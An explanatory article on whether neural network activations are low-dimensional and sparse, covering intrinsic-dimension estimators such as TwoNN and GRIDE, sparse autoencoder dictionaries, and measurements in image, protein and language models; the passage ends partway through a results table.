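# The intrinsic dimension of neural network activations and whether they have a sparse, interpretable structure

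## What do "low-dimensional" and "sparse" mean for a network's activations?

A neural network's activations are the numbers it computes as it turns an input into an output. The network consists of a series of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list, called the layer's activation vector for that input. In a current language model, this vector has thousands of entries, and none of them is labeled with a meaning.

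Researchers have made two claims about the structure of activation vectors. One is that the vectors are low-dimensional, meaning they vary in far fewer independent ways than their length allows. The other is that they are sparse, meaning each vector is a sum of a few meaningful parts drawn from a very large stock. The low-dimensional claim grows out of the manifold hypothesis, the idea that real-life data with many measurements per item often lie on a surface of few dimensions. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) applies this hypothesis to language models. The sparse claim has a precursor in work on images. Olshausen and Field showed in 1996 that a few patterns from a large standard set are enough to represent an image, according to *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024).

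### Inside one language model

For example, Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024, has roughly eight billion weights, hence the "8B" in its name. The weights are numbers that are set during training and stay the same for every input, whereas the model computes new activations for each one.

It first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, about four characters long on average in English. For each token it looks up a starting vector of 4,096 numbers. Then come 32 layers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model family. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron") processes each token's vector separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes 4,096 numbers of its own and adds them on. If x is the vector that enters a layer, a the output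 of the attention block and m the output of the MLP block, then the vector that leaves the layer is

x + a + m.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. After the 32nd layer, it is the sum of the starting vector and 64 block outputs. A final step converts it into a score for each of 128,000 possible next tokens.

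In transformers, the type of network to which nearly all language models belong, "neuron" usually means a hidden unit of an MLP block. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way. Each MLP block in Llama 3 8B has 14,336 neurons, for a total of 458,752 in the model. A neuron takes weighted sums of the numbers that reach the block and turns them, through a nonlinear function, into a single number, its activation. It also has a fixed output vector of 4,096 numbers. The block multiplies each neuron's output vector by that neuron's activation and adds up the results.

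The 4,096 entries of the residual stream are not neurons in this sense. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that takes input from it or adds output to it, and get a model that behaves identically but has different numbers in every position. So there is no particular reason for entry 1,207 to mean anything. If the stream has readable parts, one should look for them among directions, which are fixed patterns across all 4,096 entries. Rotating the neurons would change the model's behavior, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

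An activation vector is a point in a space with 4,096 axes, and ten thousand texts give a cloud of ten thousand points. Cheng and colleagues collected clouds of this kind by feeding 20-token passages to several models. At each layer, they recorded the vector of the last token, the only one that can depend on the whole passage. "Low-dimensional" describes the shape of the cloud, and "sparse" describes what each point in it is made of.

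### Three ways to count dimensions

Suppose a thin wire is curled up in a room so that it bends in all three directions. Its intrinsic dimension is 1, because one number, the distance along the wire from one end, fixes any point on it. Its linear dimension is 3, because no straight line or flat sheet contains it, and it takes three straight directions to do so. The ambient dimension is the dimension of the room, which is also 3 and doesn't depend on the wire.

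Pressing the wire flat against the floor reduces its linear dimension to 2, and pulling it straight reduces that to 1. Its intrinsic dimension is 1 and its ambient dimension is 3 throughout.

The residual stream of Llama 3 8B has an ambient dimension of 4,096. Meta's engineers chose that number when they designed the model, and it carries no information about how the activations behave. The other two dimensions depend on the cloud of activations.

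To find the linear dimension, researchers usually turn to principal component analysis. This method finds the straight direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining spread, and so on. Write λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ and so on for the variance along each direction, in falling order. The linear dimension is the smallest k for which λ₁ + … + λₖ reaches a chosen share of the total variance. A common choice is 80 percent, according to Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, a review of the same question for recordings from brains. A stricter threshold gives a larger k, so a linear dimension means little without its threshold. (Jazayeri and Ostojic call this quantity the embedding dimension. In language models "embedding" already refers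 to the token vectors.)

The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of continuous variables needed to specify a point on the shape the activations form, even if that shape is curved. Jazayeri and Ostojic give an example from mice, in which Chaudhuri and colleagues recorded from cells that track the direction the head is facing. The activity formed a ring, so it could be described by one variable, the angle around the ring, which matched the direction of the head. But the ring was twisted, so it took many straight directions to contain it. Principal component analysis, which finds only straight directions, would have missed on its own that one variable was enough.

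When researchers call activations low-dimensional, they mostly mean that the intrinsic dimension is far below the ambient dimension. The linear dimension can still be high. For example, a thin wire has an intrinsic dimension of one, but in a 4,096-dimensional space it could bend through all 4,096 dimensions.

An intrinsic dimension applies to a particular network, layer, set of inputs and scale. Scale matters even for a wire, which has a visible thickness under a magnifying glass and so looks three-dimensional. From across the room, a tight tangle of it looks like a solid ball. Cheng and colleagues describe the same problem with activations. Noise hides the true dimension at very short distances, and the curvature of the shape distorts it at very long ones. The choice of texts also matters. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni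 and Macocco, 2026) reports a higher dimension for nouns than for prepositions in Qwen3-8B, another model with 4,096-number vectors, but the order reversed once the two samples were matched for the number of different words.

### A sum of a few directions

The sparse hypothesis fits in one formula. For an activation vector h,

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ, where almost all of the f's are zero.

Each w is a direction, a list of 4,096 numbers that stays the same for every input, and the n directions together form the dictionary. Each f is a strength, which changes from input to input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the theoretical model with an equals sign; the ≈ here allows for whatever the sum fails to capture in a real network. Two of the survey's examples of features are "is written in French" and "mentions a dog". On a French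 sentence about a dog, the strengths for those two features and some others would be above zero, while the strengths for computer code or tax law would be zero.

Any list of 4,096 numbers satisfies the formula, because it is a weighted sum of the 4,096 axes, with one term per entry. The hypothesis gets its content from the conditions on the sum, and *Llama Scope* (He et al.) lists four. The vector must break up into independent, interpretable features. Each feature must have a direction, and the size of its coefficient must give its strength. Only a few features may be active at a time. There must also be more features than the vector has entries, so n is greater than 4,096. With more directions than entries, the same vector has infinitely many expansions in the dictionary, so the limit on active features is needed to choose among them.

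The condition about directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. In the standard example, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) clarify in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the features can be very complicated functions of the text, and that only the step from the features' strengths to the activation vector has to be linear.

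A feature is harder to define than the formula suggests. Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three definitions and did not commit to any. In the one they mostly had in mind, a feature is something to which a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron. For most purposes, a looser definition is enough, in which a feature is a property of the input that the network is thought to represent, whether or not any method has found it.

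"Sparse" describes the strengths f. Each activation vector is built from only a few dictionary entries, so most of the strengths are zero, even though the vector itself is generally full of nonzero numbers. If each of n features is active on a share p of inputs, then an average of p × n features are active per input, and the hypothesis is that this product is small compared with n. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild activation vectors from a few dictionary entries, on the model Qwen3-1.7B. Their dictionaries had about 16,000 or 65,000 entries, and they aimed for an average of 80 or 160 active at a time. With 80 active out of 65,000, roughly one entry in 800 is used for each vector.

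A feature is interpretable if a person can describe in words when it is active, and that description predicts its activity on new text. A more demanding test is to change the feature's strength and check whether the network's output changes as one would expect from the description. The two tests can give different results because, as Shi and colleagues warn, a phrase may describe a feature very well even when the network does not use it.

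An MLP block's output is already a weighted sum of fixed directions, with the neurons' activations as weights, so the neurons are the obvious candidates for a dictionary. If each neuron represented one thing, there would be little left to discover, but many appear to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated kinds of input. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly.

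The definition needs the word "seemingly" because Cammarata, who worked on the early evidence, now thinks the field misread it. Whether a neuron looks coherent can depend on whether one examines its inputs or its outputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B that is involved in handling both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John".

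### What a readable activation would be good for

People who build and use large models keep discovering abilities in them, some harmful, that nobody knew about, even years after training. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues gave this in 2021 as a reason to reverse-engineer networks, much as a programmer might recover source code from a compiled program. They hoped this would help explain known safety problems, find new ones and perhaps anticipate those of later models. The job would be much easier if the sparse hypothesis holds. An overseer could then look up the descriptions of the hundred or so active features and check whether any is a cause for concern, instead of having to make sense of 4,096 numbers at once.

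The parts could also be used to control a model. He, Wang and colleagues looked for dictionary entries that were often and strongly active while a Qwen3 model was refusing a request for help with hacking. They could steer models towards refusal by acting on selected entries. Shi and colleagues review similar uses, from monitoring for a given concept to removing a piece of knowledge. All of these uses assume that the entries correspond to something in the network and that their sum doesn't leave out too much of the activation. Someone who relies on an incomplete or invented list of parts to oversee a model could be worse off than someone who knows they can't read the model's state.

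The intrinsic dimension is the number of variables needed to describe the activations, but it doesn't identify those variables. Researchers can still use it to locate where in a network something happens. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension at each layer of 28 open models as they answered multiple-choice questions. The dimension typically rose and then fell, and in most models it peaked near the layer where a confident answer first became visible.

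### Tens of dimensions, thousands of features

Both lines of research have produced figures that are hard to compare. Cheng and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations in five language models, including Llama 3 8B. The activation vectors in all five models have 4,096 numbers, and the estimates were on the order of ten. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) gives estimates of about 15 to 22 for smaller models, whose vectors have 768 to 2,048 numbers.

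The dictionaries are much larger. In *Llama Scope*, He and colleagues extracted dictionaries of 32,768 and 131,072 directions from Llama 3.1 8B, a later release with the same vector length. These are 8 and 32 times the number of entries in the vector. The paper also lists dictionaries for larger models, with up to 16 million directions for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 34 million for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

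The estimates are hundreds of times smaller than one would expect if tens of thousands of features can each be present or absent. In that case, the activations should vary in thousands of ways, up to the limit of 4,096. The estimates are even smaller than the 80 or 160 entries that He, Wang and colleagues allowed for a single vector. Why does it take a dictionary of a hundred thousand directions, or millions, to describe a cloud of points with some tens of degrees of freedom?

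## How is the intrinsic dimension of activations measured?

Researchers have to infer the dimension of a cloud of activation vectors from a finite sample. Linear methods fit a flat subspace to the whole cloud. Nearest-neighbour methods use the distances between each point and the few points closest to it, so they can also estimate the dimension of curved shapes.

### Linear measures

The variances λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ and so on from principal component analysis are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of vector entries varies together. If a cloud has variances of 4, 1 and 1 in three directions and zero in all others, the first two directions account for 83 percent of the total. The linear dimension is then 2 with a threshold of 80 percent and 3 with a threshold of 90 percent.

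The participation ratio needs no threshold. It is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

For variances of 4, 1 and 1, the participation ratio is 36/18 = 2. If n directions have equal variance and the rest have none, it is n. The more unequal the variances, the lower it gets.

The two linear measures can differ widely. If a cloud of points has a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in each of a thousand others, it takes 781 directions to reach 80 percent of the variance, but the participation ratio is only 110, because squaring the variances gives the largest one so much weight.

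Both measures tend to overestimate the intrinsic dimension of curved shapes. One remedy is to apply them to patches small enough to be nearly flat. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, describes two versions. Little and colleagues ran principal component analysis inside balls of growing radius and looked for a gap between a few large variances and many small ones. Recanatesi and colleagues computed the participation ratio inside such balls. But k points span at most k − 1 directions, and a patch small enough to be nearly flat may contain very few points.

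### From two distances to a dimension

Nearest-neighbour methods estimate dimension from how quickly the number of neighbours around a point grows with distance. Doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours on a line, quadruples it on a flat sheet, and multiplies it by 2ᵈ in d dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, give the formal definition of this dimension, called the pointwise dimension. If P(r) is the share of the data within distance r of a point, the dimension at that point is the limit of log P(r) / log r as r shrinks to zero.

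Counting neighbours accurately at several radii requires a number of points that grows exponentially with the dimension. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) proposed TwoNN, short for "two nearest neighbours", which uses only two distances per point. These are the distance r₁ to the nearest neighbour and the distance r₂ to the second nearest. TwoNN then computes their ratio, μ = r₂/r₁.

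The method assumes that the points around the chosen one are scattered at random with a constant density, at least as far out as r₂. If the second neighbour is at distance r₂, then exactly one point lies closer, and it is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂. The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to the d-th power of its radius. The chance that the nearest neighbour lies within r₂/x of the center is therefore (1/x)ᵈ. But this happens exactly when μ is greater than x, so

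P(μ > x) = x⁻ᵈ, for x ≥ 1.

This is a Pareto distribution with the dimension d as its exponent. Facco and colleagues derived it from the volumes of the shells between successive neighbours. The density cancels in both derivations because r₁ and r₂ both shrink in a crowded region and their ratio stays the same. The density can therefore vary between regions, as long as it is roughly constant between each point and its second neighbour.

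The natural logarithm of μ then follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/d. The average log ratio over all N points is thus an estimate of 1/d, and turning it upside down gives the estimate of the dimension:

d ≈ N / (log μ₁ + log μ₂ + … + log μ_N).

Suppose five points have ratios of 1.02, 1.05, 1.03, 1.08 and 1.04. Their logarithms are 0.0198, 0.0488, 0.0296, 0.0770 and 0.0392, which add up to about 0.214. The estimated dimension is 5/0.214, or about 23.

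Five points are far too few. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022) derived confidence intervals for the estimate in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, and in this example the 95 percent interval runs from about 8 to 48. With 10,000 points, the standard error would be about 1 percent of the dimension if the assumptions hold.

All five ratios in the example are close to 1, which is typical of high dimensions. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface, so the nearest and second-nearest neighbours are at almost the same distance. The average ratio is d/(d − 1), which is 2 in two dimensions, 1.045 in 23 dimensions and 1.01 in 100. Small distortions of the ratios therefore have a large effect on the estimate. Adding 0.01 to each of the five ratios lowers it from 23 to 19.

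A few very large ratios can also distort the estimate. Facco and colleagues estimated the dimension by fitting a straight line to the distribution of the ratios. They tested this on 2,500 artificial points with a true dimension of 20 and some extreme outliers, and got an estimate of 6. When they left out the 10 percent of points with the largest ratios, the estimate rose to 22. Leaving these points out made almost no difference for data without extreme outliers. The estimate for a 14-dimensional cube went from 14.1 to 13.9, and the estimate for a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions stayed at 2.0.

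### Using more neighbours

The maximum likelihood estimator of Levina and Bickel is older than TwoNN and uses the k nearest neighbours of each point. If rⱼ is the distance to the j-th neighbour, the estimate at one point is

(k − 1) / [log(rₖ/r₁) + log(rₖ/r₂) + … + log(rₖ/rₖ₋₁)].

With k = 2 this becomes 1/log(r₂/r₁), the TwoNN formula for a single point, so the two methods differ only in how they combine the points. Levina and Bickel averaged the estimates, which gives 29 for the five ratios above. MacKay and Ghahramani later pointed out that, under the theory, the correct method is to average the inverses and then invert the result, which gives 23 again. Researchers now usually use this correction.

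GRIDE, which Denti and colleagues introduced in their 2022 paper, compares the distance to neighbour k with the distance to neighbour 2k. (The general version allows any two neighbours, but they recommend this spacing.) A ball that holds twice as many points has twice the volume, so in d dimensions its radius is larger by a factor of about 2 to the power 1/d. That is 1.41 for two dimensions and 1.035 for twenty. For smaller k, chance plays a bigger role, and the ratio μ = r₂ₖ/rₖ has the probability density

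f(μ) = d (μᵈ − 1)ᵏ⁻¹ / [B(k, k) μ^((2k−1)d + 1)],

where B is the beta function, a standard mathematical function that here makes the total probability equal 1. With k = 1 this is the Pareto distribution of TwoNN. No formula gives the best-fitting d directly, but the likelihood has a single peak, and a computer finds it in a fraction of a second.

GRIDE and the maximum likelihood estimator both assume that density is constant out to the farthest neighbour they use, a stronger assumption than TwoNN's. They also treat the points as independent, although nearby points share neighbours. Denti and colleagues argue that this affects GRIDE less because it uses only two distances per point instead of all k.

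### Choosing the scale

Researchers look beyond the second neighbour to keep noise from inflating the estimate. Facco and colleagues give the example of a molecule with N atoms, which can in principle move in 3N ways. Most of these movements are tiny vibrations, and only a few "soft" directions allow sizeable changes, but with enough data a strictly local method would count all 3N. A language model's activations contain no measurement error apart from rounding, so "noise" here can only mean variation too small to matter, and researchers have to decide how small that is.

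To demonstrate the problem, Denti and colleagues used 5,000 points along a spiral curve in three dimensions, with random noise added to each coordinate. The curve's true dimension is 1, but TwoNN gave 2.99. The GRIDE estimate fell from 3.01 for neighbours 2 and 4 to 2.70 for neighbours 100 and 200, 1.56 for neighbours 250 and 500, and 0.997 for neighbours 750 and 1,500.

Before GRIDE, researchers usually estimated the dimension at larger distances by discarding data, since the remaining points are farther apart. Facco and colleagues recommended this for TwoNN, but it wastes information. When Denti and colleagues kept only one in a thousand points of the spiral, the estimate was 1.7, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 4.4.

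In a scale analysis, a researcher computes the estimate for k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, plots the results and looks for a plateau, a range of k over which the estimate hardly changes. The researcher takes the value at the plateau as the intrinsic dimension.

However, estimates can plateau at the wrong dimension. On the noisy spiral, the estimates for the smallest neighbourhoods agree closely at 3. The scale also depends on the sample size as well as k. In a sample ten times as large, the k-th neighbour is closer, so two studies with the same k may measure dimension at different distances.

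Studies of language models have chosen the scale in different ways. Cheng and colleagues chose k by eye from a plateau in the estimates for each combination of model, text collection and layer, and report that their estimates are robust to changes in scale. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, examined the scales for one prompt and used neighbours 2 and 4 throughout their main analysis. Schulte and Rügamer averaged the estimates from six scales, from neighbours 1 and 2 up to neighbours 32 and 64.

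Neighbourhoods that are too large also distort the estimate. Curvature raises it, because points on a curved surface spread in more directions over a large neighbourhood than over a small one. The edges of the cloud lower it, because a ball that reaches past an edge contains fewer points than its volume suggests. When Denti and colleagues applied GRIDE to filled cubes of two to ten dimensions, the estimates fell towards 1 as the neighbourhoods approached the size of the whole cloud.

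Error bars do not reveal this. For a flat two-dimensional cloud, Doimo obtained 1.930 ± 0.001 with k = 256. This interval excludes the correct value of 2, and it is narrow because the ratio is very stable for distant neighbours. Doimo recommends comparing the observed distribution of ratios with the theoretical one, which at least exposes the worst cases.

Real data may have no plateau. Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues (2026), in *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification*, found none in two collections of handwritten digits, whether they fixed the radius of the neighbourhoods or the number of neighbours. They propose choosing a separate neighbourhood for each point, using a procedure that starts from the TwoNN estimate and enlarges each neighbourhood until a statistical test detects a change in density. Because the test requires a value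 for the dimension, the procedure then computes a new estimate and repeats the process with it, usually settling within five rounds.

On MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 digit images with 784 pixels each, this lowered the estimate from 15.2 to 13.5. On a noisy artificial surface with a true dimension of 2, it gave 2.35, whereas estimates from neighbourhoods of a fixed radius had shown no plateau near 2. That surface still failed a check of the method's assumptions by the usual statistical standards, but with 20,000 points even a small departure from the assumptions is enough to fail.

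One of the few real datasets with a widely accepted intrinsic dimension is a set of 698 images of a face. The images differ in the horizontal and vertical angle of the head and in the direction of the light, so the dimension should be 3. In Doimo's tests, TwoNN and GRIDE both gave about 3.5 at small scales and about 4 at larger ones. An error of that size would matter little for activations, because nobody knows their intrinsic dimension to within one.

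### What goes into the cloud

An image classifier typically produces one activation vector per image at each layer, so a set of images directly gives a cloud of points. A language model produces a vector for every token of every text, so researchers have to choose which vectors to use.

Cheng and colleagues kept only the last token's activations from each text, so their measurements describe how the model's state varies from one text to another. They drew five samples of 10,000 texts from each of three text collections to see how much the estimates varied. For two of their models, they repeated the measurement with texts of 128 tokens instead of 20 and got very similar results.

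Viswanathan and colleagues instead made a point cloud from all the tokens of a single prompt, because a transformer's tokens interact within a prompt and a sample of last tokens from unrelated texts doesn't capture those interactions. They cut prompts to 1,024 tokens, estimated a dimension for each prompt at each layer, and averaged over 2,244 prompts. Each prompt gives only a small sample, so they consider the estimates reliable only for prompts of about 500 tokens or more.

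Viswanathan and colleagues report that a cloud of last tokens from many texts typically has a dimension of about 40, while a cloud of tokens from a single prompt has a dimension of about 10. Shuffling the tokens within each text lowers the dimension of a last-token cloud in the middle layers, as Cheng and colleagues found, but raises that of a single-prompt cloud. Viswanathan and colleagues explain that the tokens of a coherent text are related in meaning, which keeps their vectors in fewer directions, and shuffling destroys those relations. The last tokens of unrelated texts have little in common, so the dimension of their cloud mostly reflects how varied the texts are.

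A third option is to average the vectors of all tokens in a sequence. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, did this for transformers trained on proteins and images, which let them compare proteins of different lengths. They took the vectors after the first normalization step of each block, while Cheng and colleagues took them from the residual stream. Normalization rescales the vectors and so changes the distances between them, which are the only information these estimators use.

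### Why high dimensions come out too low

Nearest-neighbour methods tend to underestimate the true dimension when it is high. Doimo sampled 32,000 points evenly from cubes of known dimension and applied GRIDE. For the two-dimensional cube, the estimate was 1.97 using the 1st and 2nd nearest neighbours and 1.98 using the 16th and 32nd. For the 50-dimensional cube, the same pairs of neighbours gave estimates of 34 and 30.

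The cause is a shortage of points. Spacing points a tenth of a side apart takes about ten points along a line, a hundred in a square and 10⁵⁰ in a 50-dimensional cube. With only 32,000 points in that cube, a point's nearest neighbour is typically farther away than the length of the cube's side. A method that relies on a constant density close to each point then has no nearby points to use.

Nearly all the points are also close to an edge. The region within a twentieth of the width from a side makes up 19 percent of a square's area but 99.5 percent of a 50-dimensional cube's volume. A ball growing around most points therefore soon extends past the edge into empty space, and it gains neighbours more slowly than it would in the interior. This puts the second neighbour farther out than the theory predicts, which raises the ratio and lowers the estimated dimension.

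*Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) concludes that estimates in high dimensions should be treated as lower bounds. Schulte and Rügamer tested TwoNN and the maximum likelihood estimator on data of known dimension and found that the underestimate grows drastically as the true dimension rises. Cheng and colleagues' sample of 10,000 texts is less than a third the size of Doimo's, so an estimate of 30 from it could easily come from a cloud of 50 dimensions or more. Collecting more texts helps very little, because the number required grows exponentially with the dimension.

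Many researchers accept the bias and rely on comparisons between layers. This works only if the bias affects every layer similarly, and Schulte and Rügamer argue that it does not.

Another response is to calibrate the estimate against simulations. A method called DANCo generates artificial samples for each candidate dimension and selects the dimension whose samples best match the distances and angles in the real data. Each sample has as many points as the real data, so the shortage of points affects both. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, report that DANCo is consistently among the most accurate methods on clean test data.

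Calibration works only if the simulated points resemble the real ones. DANCo draws its simulated points evenly from a solid ball, but a network's activation vectors can differ greatly in length. When Huang and colleagues tested DANCo on artificial data with a dimension of 70 and widely varying lengths, it gave an estimate of 22.8. They then revised the method to match only the spread of the angles and ignore their average, and the estimate rose to 66.7. In four image networks, at the layer where the revised estimate peaked, the original estimate was 100 to 214 dimensions lower.

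## What dimensions have been found in trained networks?

The older measurements come from networks that process photographs. *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations* (Gong, Boddeti and Jain, 2018) estimates the intrinsic dimension for two networks that each turn an image into 512 numbers. The estimate is 16 for a face-recognition network and 19 for a general-purpose image network (a ResNet).

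They also tested whether so few numbers are enough by training another network to compress the 512 numbers to 16 or 19. With 19 numbers, 77.0 percent of photographs from 100 categories were classified correctly, compared with 83.4 percent with all 512. For faces, compressing to 16 numbers reduced the share of true matches that the system accepted from 71 to 60 percent, with the threshold set to let through one false match in a thousand. Most of the useful information therefore fits into very few numbers. Some was lost, either because the true dimensions are somewhat higher or because the compression was imperfect.

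### The rise and fall in image networks

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, measured how intrinsic dimension changes from layer to layer in 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in about a thousand categories. The networks came from the AlexNet, VGG and ResNet families, which were standard in the 2010s. For each of the seven largest categories, the team applied TwoNN to the activation vectors of 500 images at each layer.

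Ansuini and colleagues found that the estimated intrinsic dimension rose in the early layers, reached a peak or plateau, and then fell towards the output. In the VGG and ResNet networks, it peaked at between 100 and 120, a fifth to two fifths of the way through. They treated every estimate above about 20 as a lower bound. The activation vectors have far more components than these estimated dimensions. In a version of VGG-16 they had adapted to computer-generated views of 40 objects, one layer had about 100,000 numbers per image and an estimated dimension of 19.

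In September 2026, Huang and colleagues applied TwoNN to the same seven categories and closely reproduced the 2019 AlexNet curve. The median dimension was 29.7 for the input images, 69.1, 65.3 and 38.6 after the network's three pooling steps, and 28.0, 21.7 and 17.2 in its last three layers. The height of the peak depends strongly on the method. After the second pooling step, two versions of their calibrated estimator gave 17 and 115, compared with TwoNN's 65.

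Training produces this shape. When Ansuini and colleagues gave VGG-16 random weights, the intrinsic dimension was nearly the same at every layer. The linear dimension had much the same profile in the trained and random networks, so principal component analysis alone would not have revealed this effect of training.

The two measures also give different values. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, just before the output, it took about 200 straight directions to account for 90 percent of the variance, while TwoNN estimated a dimension of about 18. To check that the gap came from curvature and not from a fault in the estimator, Ansuini and colleagues generated artificial points with the same variances and correlations but no other structure. The TwoNN estimate for these points was far higher and kept growing with the sample size, while the estimate for the real activations was low and stable.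 The real activations must therefore have structure that variances and correlations don't capture, as points on a curved surface would.

The variances of the principal directions declined smoothly, with no gap between a few large ones and many small ones. Brain recordings show a similar decline. Stringer and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, recorded about 10,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice looking at 2,800 natural images. The variance along the n-th principal direction fell roughly as 1/n. They showed mathematically that if it fell much more slowly, tiny changes in an image could cause large changes in the response. Pospisil and Pillow (2024) reanalysed the recordings and concluded that the variance of the later directions falls faster than 1/n. Lehky and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the responses of higher visual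 areas in monkeys to objects have a dimension of around a hundred, and *Statistics of Visual Responses to Object Stimuli from Primate AIT Neurons* (2016) reports a similar figure for three layers of a VGG network. The mouse variances and the 2016 figure come from principal component analysis, so they should be compared with the 200 for VGG-16 rather than the 18, and they don't rule out a low intrinsic dimension.

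### Low dimension and accuracy

In the best-known result of the 2019 study, Ansuini and colleagues estimated the dimension of the last hidden layer from about 2,000 training images of all categories. The estimates ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet, in layers with 512 to 4,096 units. Networks with a lower dimension made fewer errors on new images, where an error means that the true category was not among the network's five best guesses. The correlation between dimension and error rate was 0.94 overall and 0.99 among the five ResNets alone.

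Ansuini and colleagues also trained a network on images with randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorize. The dimension of its last hidden layer stayed high, so a low dimension there seems to go with learning regularities that carry over to new images.

The 0.94 correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because the 14 networks come from three families and are not independent cases. The deeper ResNets were both more accurate and lower in dimension, so depth could have caused both. The study did not test whether lowering a network's dimension improves its accuracy.

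The relationship has not carried over well to language models. Joshi and colleagues looked for it in their 28 models that answered multiple-choice questions. Within the Llama family, a lower dimension in the last layer went with higher accuracy, but the correlation's strength varied a lot between sets of questions. The correlation disappeared across all the models that beat the baseline.

### Transformers for proteins and images

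In 2023, Valeriani and colleagues extended the layer profiles to transformers trained without labels. They studied ESM-2, a family of models that fill in missing amino acids in a protein, and Image GPT, which predicts an image piece by piece. Each point in their clouds was the averaged vector for one protein or image, with about 25,000 proteins or 90,000 images in a cloud.

Intrinsic dimension peaked early in both ESM-2 and Image GPT, and the peak was higher in larger models. It was about 20, 25 and 32 in ESM-2 models with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters, and about 25, 28 and 32 in Image GPT models with 76 million, 455 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

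In the protein models, the dimension then dropped to between 5 and 7 and stayed there for more than half of the layers, although the vectors had between 480 and 2,560 components. Facco and colleagues had earlier found a dimension of 6 to 12 by comparing protein sequences directly, without a neural network. The agreement suggests that the plateau reflects how proteins vary and is not a peculiarity of the models. The dimension rose again towards the output, almost to its level at the input. Valeriani and colleagues attribute this rise to the model's task, which is to recover the particular amino acids that are missing.

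The image models had no such plateau. Their dimension fell to about 22 at roughly 40 percent of the way through the network, then rose to a second, shallower peak in the two larger models. The value of 22 is within the range that Ansuini and colleagues found in the last hidden layers of their classifiers, which were trained on the same photographs, but with labels.

Valeriani and colleagues also looked at two models at different points in training. In the 650-million-parameter protein model, the early peak appeared within the first 10,000 steps. The later layers still looked like those of an untrained model at that point, and their dimension dropped substantially only between 10,000 and 30,000 steps.

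### Language models

Cheng and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations in five models with 32 layers each: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B, OPT 6.7B and OLMo 7B. They used three text collections, which were novels, Wikipedia articles and the Pile, a mixed collection of the sort used for training. The estimates were all on the order of ten, and they rose and fell across the layers in every model.

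In four of the models, the main peak in intrinsic dimension began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT it came later, from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had a second peak near the last layer, which was smaller than the first except in OLMo, where the two were equally high. The dimension was lower for the novels than for the other two collections, but the peaks began at nearly the same layers.

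The peak depends on both training and coherent text. Shuffling the words largely flattened it, and untrained models had no peak even on normal text. In versions of Pythia saved during training, the dimension grew at every layer and the peak became more pronounced as training went on. In the protein model, by contrast, training lowered the dimension of the middle layers.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (March 2026) gives exact values of the intrinsic dimension for six smaller models. The point cloud at each layer contains about 1,800 vectors, one for every token in a sample of Wikipedia passages.

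| Model | Vector length | Peak (TwoNN) | Peak (maximum likelihood) | Last layer (maximum likelihood) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
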